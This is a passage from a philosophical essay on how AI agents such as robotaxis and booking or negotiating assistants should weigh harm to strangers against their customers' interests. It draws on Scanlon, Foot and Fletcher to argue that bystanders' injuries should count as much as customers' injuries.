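Unlike the cyclist, Ana accepts the robotaxi company's terms, gets a ride and can choose another company next time. This difference matters in T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an action is wrong if every principle that allows it is one somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare each person's objection to it with the objections people would have to the alternatives.

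Suppose a principle lets an agent count injuries to non-customers at a tenth of their full weight. With one customer and one stranger, this discount changes the agent's choice only when the stranger stands to lose more than the customer stands to gain. The stranger also has no say in the matter, so he seems to have a good reason to reject the principle.

The company's cars may well be safer for the cyclist than the human drivers they replace, and the company could argue that this benefit makes up for counting his harm for less. But cars that counted his harm equally would make him safer still. The added safety therefore doesn't compensate him for the discount unless the company couldn't attract enough passengers without it, which is the adoption argument again.

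Scanlon's method has trouble with small losses to many people. In his best-known example, a man called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks after an accident in a television station. The station can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks it should, because no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's pain, and we shouldn't add up the disappointments. But the same reasoning seems to justify Ana's ten tables. Each restaurant expects to lose $30, which is no more than she gains, so none has a stronger objection than she does.

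### Doing harm and failing to help

The philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues that explain why the nanny may favour one child but not harm another. In one, you are driving to save five people from the tide and can't stop to help a sixth. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Foot thought you may drive on in the first case but not the second, although one person dies and five live in both. People have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped.

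This gives a paying customer considerable priority. A robotaxi taking Ana to hospital with chest pains may drive past a stranger with a broken ankle, though it should probably call an ambulance for him. But it must not injure him further to save her two minutes.

In a crash, though, the car must sometimes choose between harming one person and harming another, rather than between harming one and failing to help another. If it brakes hard, it may injure Ana, and if it swerves, it may injure the cyclist. Foot considered this problem in the 1967 essay that introduced the runaway tram, whose driver can steer only between a track with five men on it and a track with one. Foot says that the driver owes it to all six not to injure them, so he should do the least injury he can. If a robotaxi has the same duty towards its passenger and the cyclist, it too should choose the smaller expected injury,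 as a harm weight of 1 requires.

Some philosophers think the distinction between doing harm and allowing it makes no moral difference, because the victim dies either way. If they are right, customers lose even their claim to be helped first, unless something else supports it. Failing to help strangers would then be worse than most people believe, but that wouldn't permit the company to harm them.

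### One policy, millions of trips

A human driver who habitually favours her passenger over pedestrians may never injure anyone as a result. Suppose this habit adds one pedestrian injury per million trips. A driver who makes 20,000 trips in her life has about a 2% chance of ever causing such an injury. A robotaxi fleet that favours passengers to the same degree and makes 50 million trips a year will injure about 50 extra pedestrians a year. The company can predict that number in advance, though not who will be injured.

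At that scale, a company's setting works much like a public rule. It applies to everyone on the street, none of them can opt out, and one organisation chose it in advance. People expect public rules to treat them as equals. If a city gave pedestrians less time to cross the road in districts that paid less tax, residents would rightly be angry, even if each of them lost only a second.

Being a private business rather than a city is a poor defence for a company that protects its customers by endangering other people. A hotel may look after its guests better than people outside, since giving guests better beds doesn't endanger anyone in the street. But if it stored gas cylinders against the neighbour's wall to keep them away from its guests, it would be making its guests safer by putting the neighbour at risk.

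Thinking about policies also helps with Ana's tables. If the 9,000 cancellations from 1,000 such customers fall on 300 restaurants, each restaurant expects to lose $900, while each customer gains $30. The restaurant then has a much stronger objection than the customer, even if we compare people one at a time. A single diner booking by telephone could fairly say that she wasn't responsible for what everyone else did, but the company behind the app can't, because it supplied all 1,000 agents.

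### Everyone imposes some risk

Requiring agents to get strangers' consent before putting them at any risk would be absurd. A delivery van puts everyone it passes at some risk, and nobody could drive, cook or keep a dog if every neighbour had to consent first. Contractualists like Scanlon have to explain why people can't reasonably reject these risks too.

One objection is that the risk would not be mutual. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people who drive with normal care put each other in roughly equal danger, so none of them has a special complaint. He thought someone who creates a much greater danger than he faces from others should pay for the injuries it causes. A car that puts its passengers first is closer to this second case, because it exposes other people to a danger that they don't impose in return. Cars already endanger pedestrians more than pedestrians endanger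 them, which makes it harder to defend also counting pedestrians' injuries for less.

A stranger's harm should count as much as a customer's, but an AI agent may still impose many risks on strangers. Suppose a self-driving car can save its passenger ten minutes by taking a route that adds a 1-in-100-million chance of killing a cyclist. If a life is valued at $12 million and the passenger's time at $20 an hour, the added risk is valued at 12 cents and the time saved at about $3.30, so the car may take the quicker route. If the risk were 100 times higher, it would be valued at $12, and the car would have to take the slower route.

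### Would a fair agent be a useless advocate?

An agent that always gave equal weight to everyone's interests would be bad at selling a car. Each extra $1,000 the seller gets is $1,000 the buyer loses. Counting both equally, the agent would have no reason to prefer $15,000 to $12,000, and if the buyer were poorer, it might argue for $12,000. Before it booked Ana a table, it would have to consider whether some other couple had more to celebrate. Hardly anyone would pay for an agent like this, and people who needed help against a landlord or an insurance company would be worse off without a real advocate.

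An agent can give equal weight to strangers' injuries and still favor its customer on price, because a buyer can always refuse a price. Most people are buyers on some days and sellers on others, so they have good reason to accept a practice in which everyone may have an advocate. They have no similar reason to accept one in which advocates may injure bystanders or lie to them, just as a boxer's agreement to be hit doesn't cover the spectators.

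The defence of advocacy weakens as one side's agent gets stronger. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. That might protect Ben if he were negotiating with Ana, because he could refuse to deal with her agent. But he has no chance to refuse when they both want the last plumber of the evening and his free agent is always a few seconds behind hers.

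Losing an appointment can also be much worse than losing a bargain. If Ben is healthy and has a spare heater, Ana's agent may reasonably take the slot, because somebody has to go without. If he is 85 and has pneumonia, a night without heating could kill him, and an agent that has this information shouldn't compete for his slot as it would for any other.
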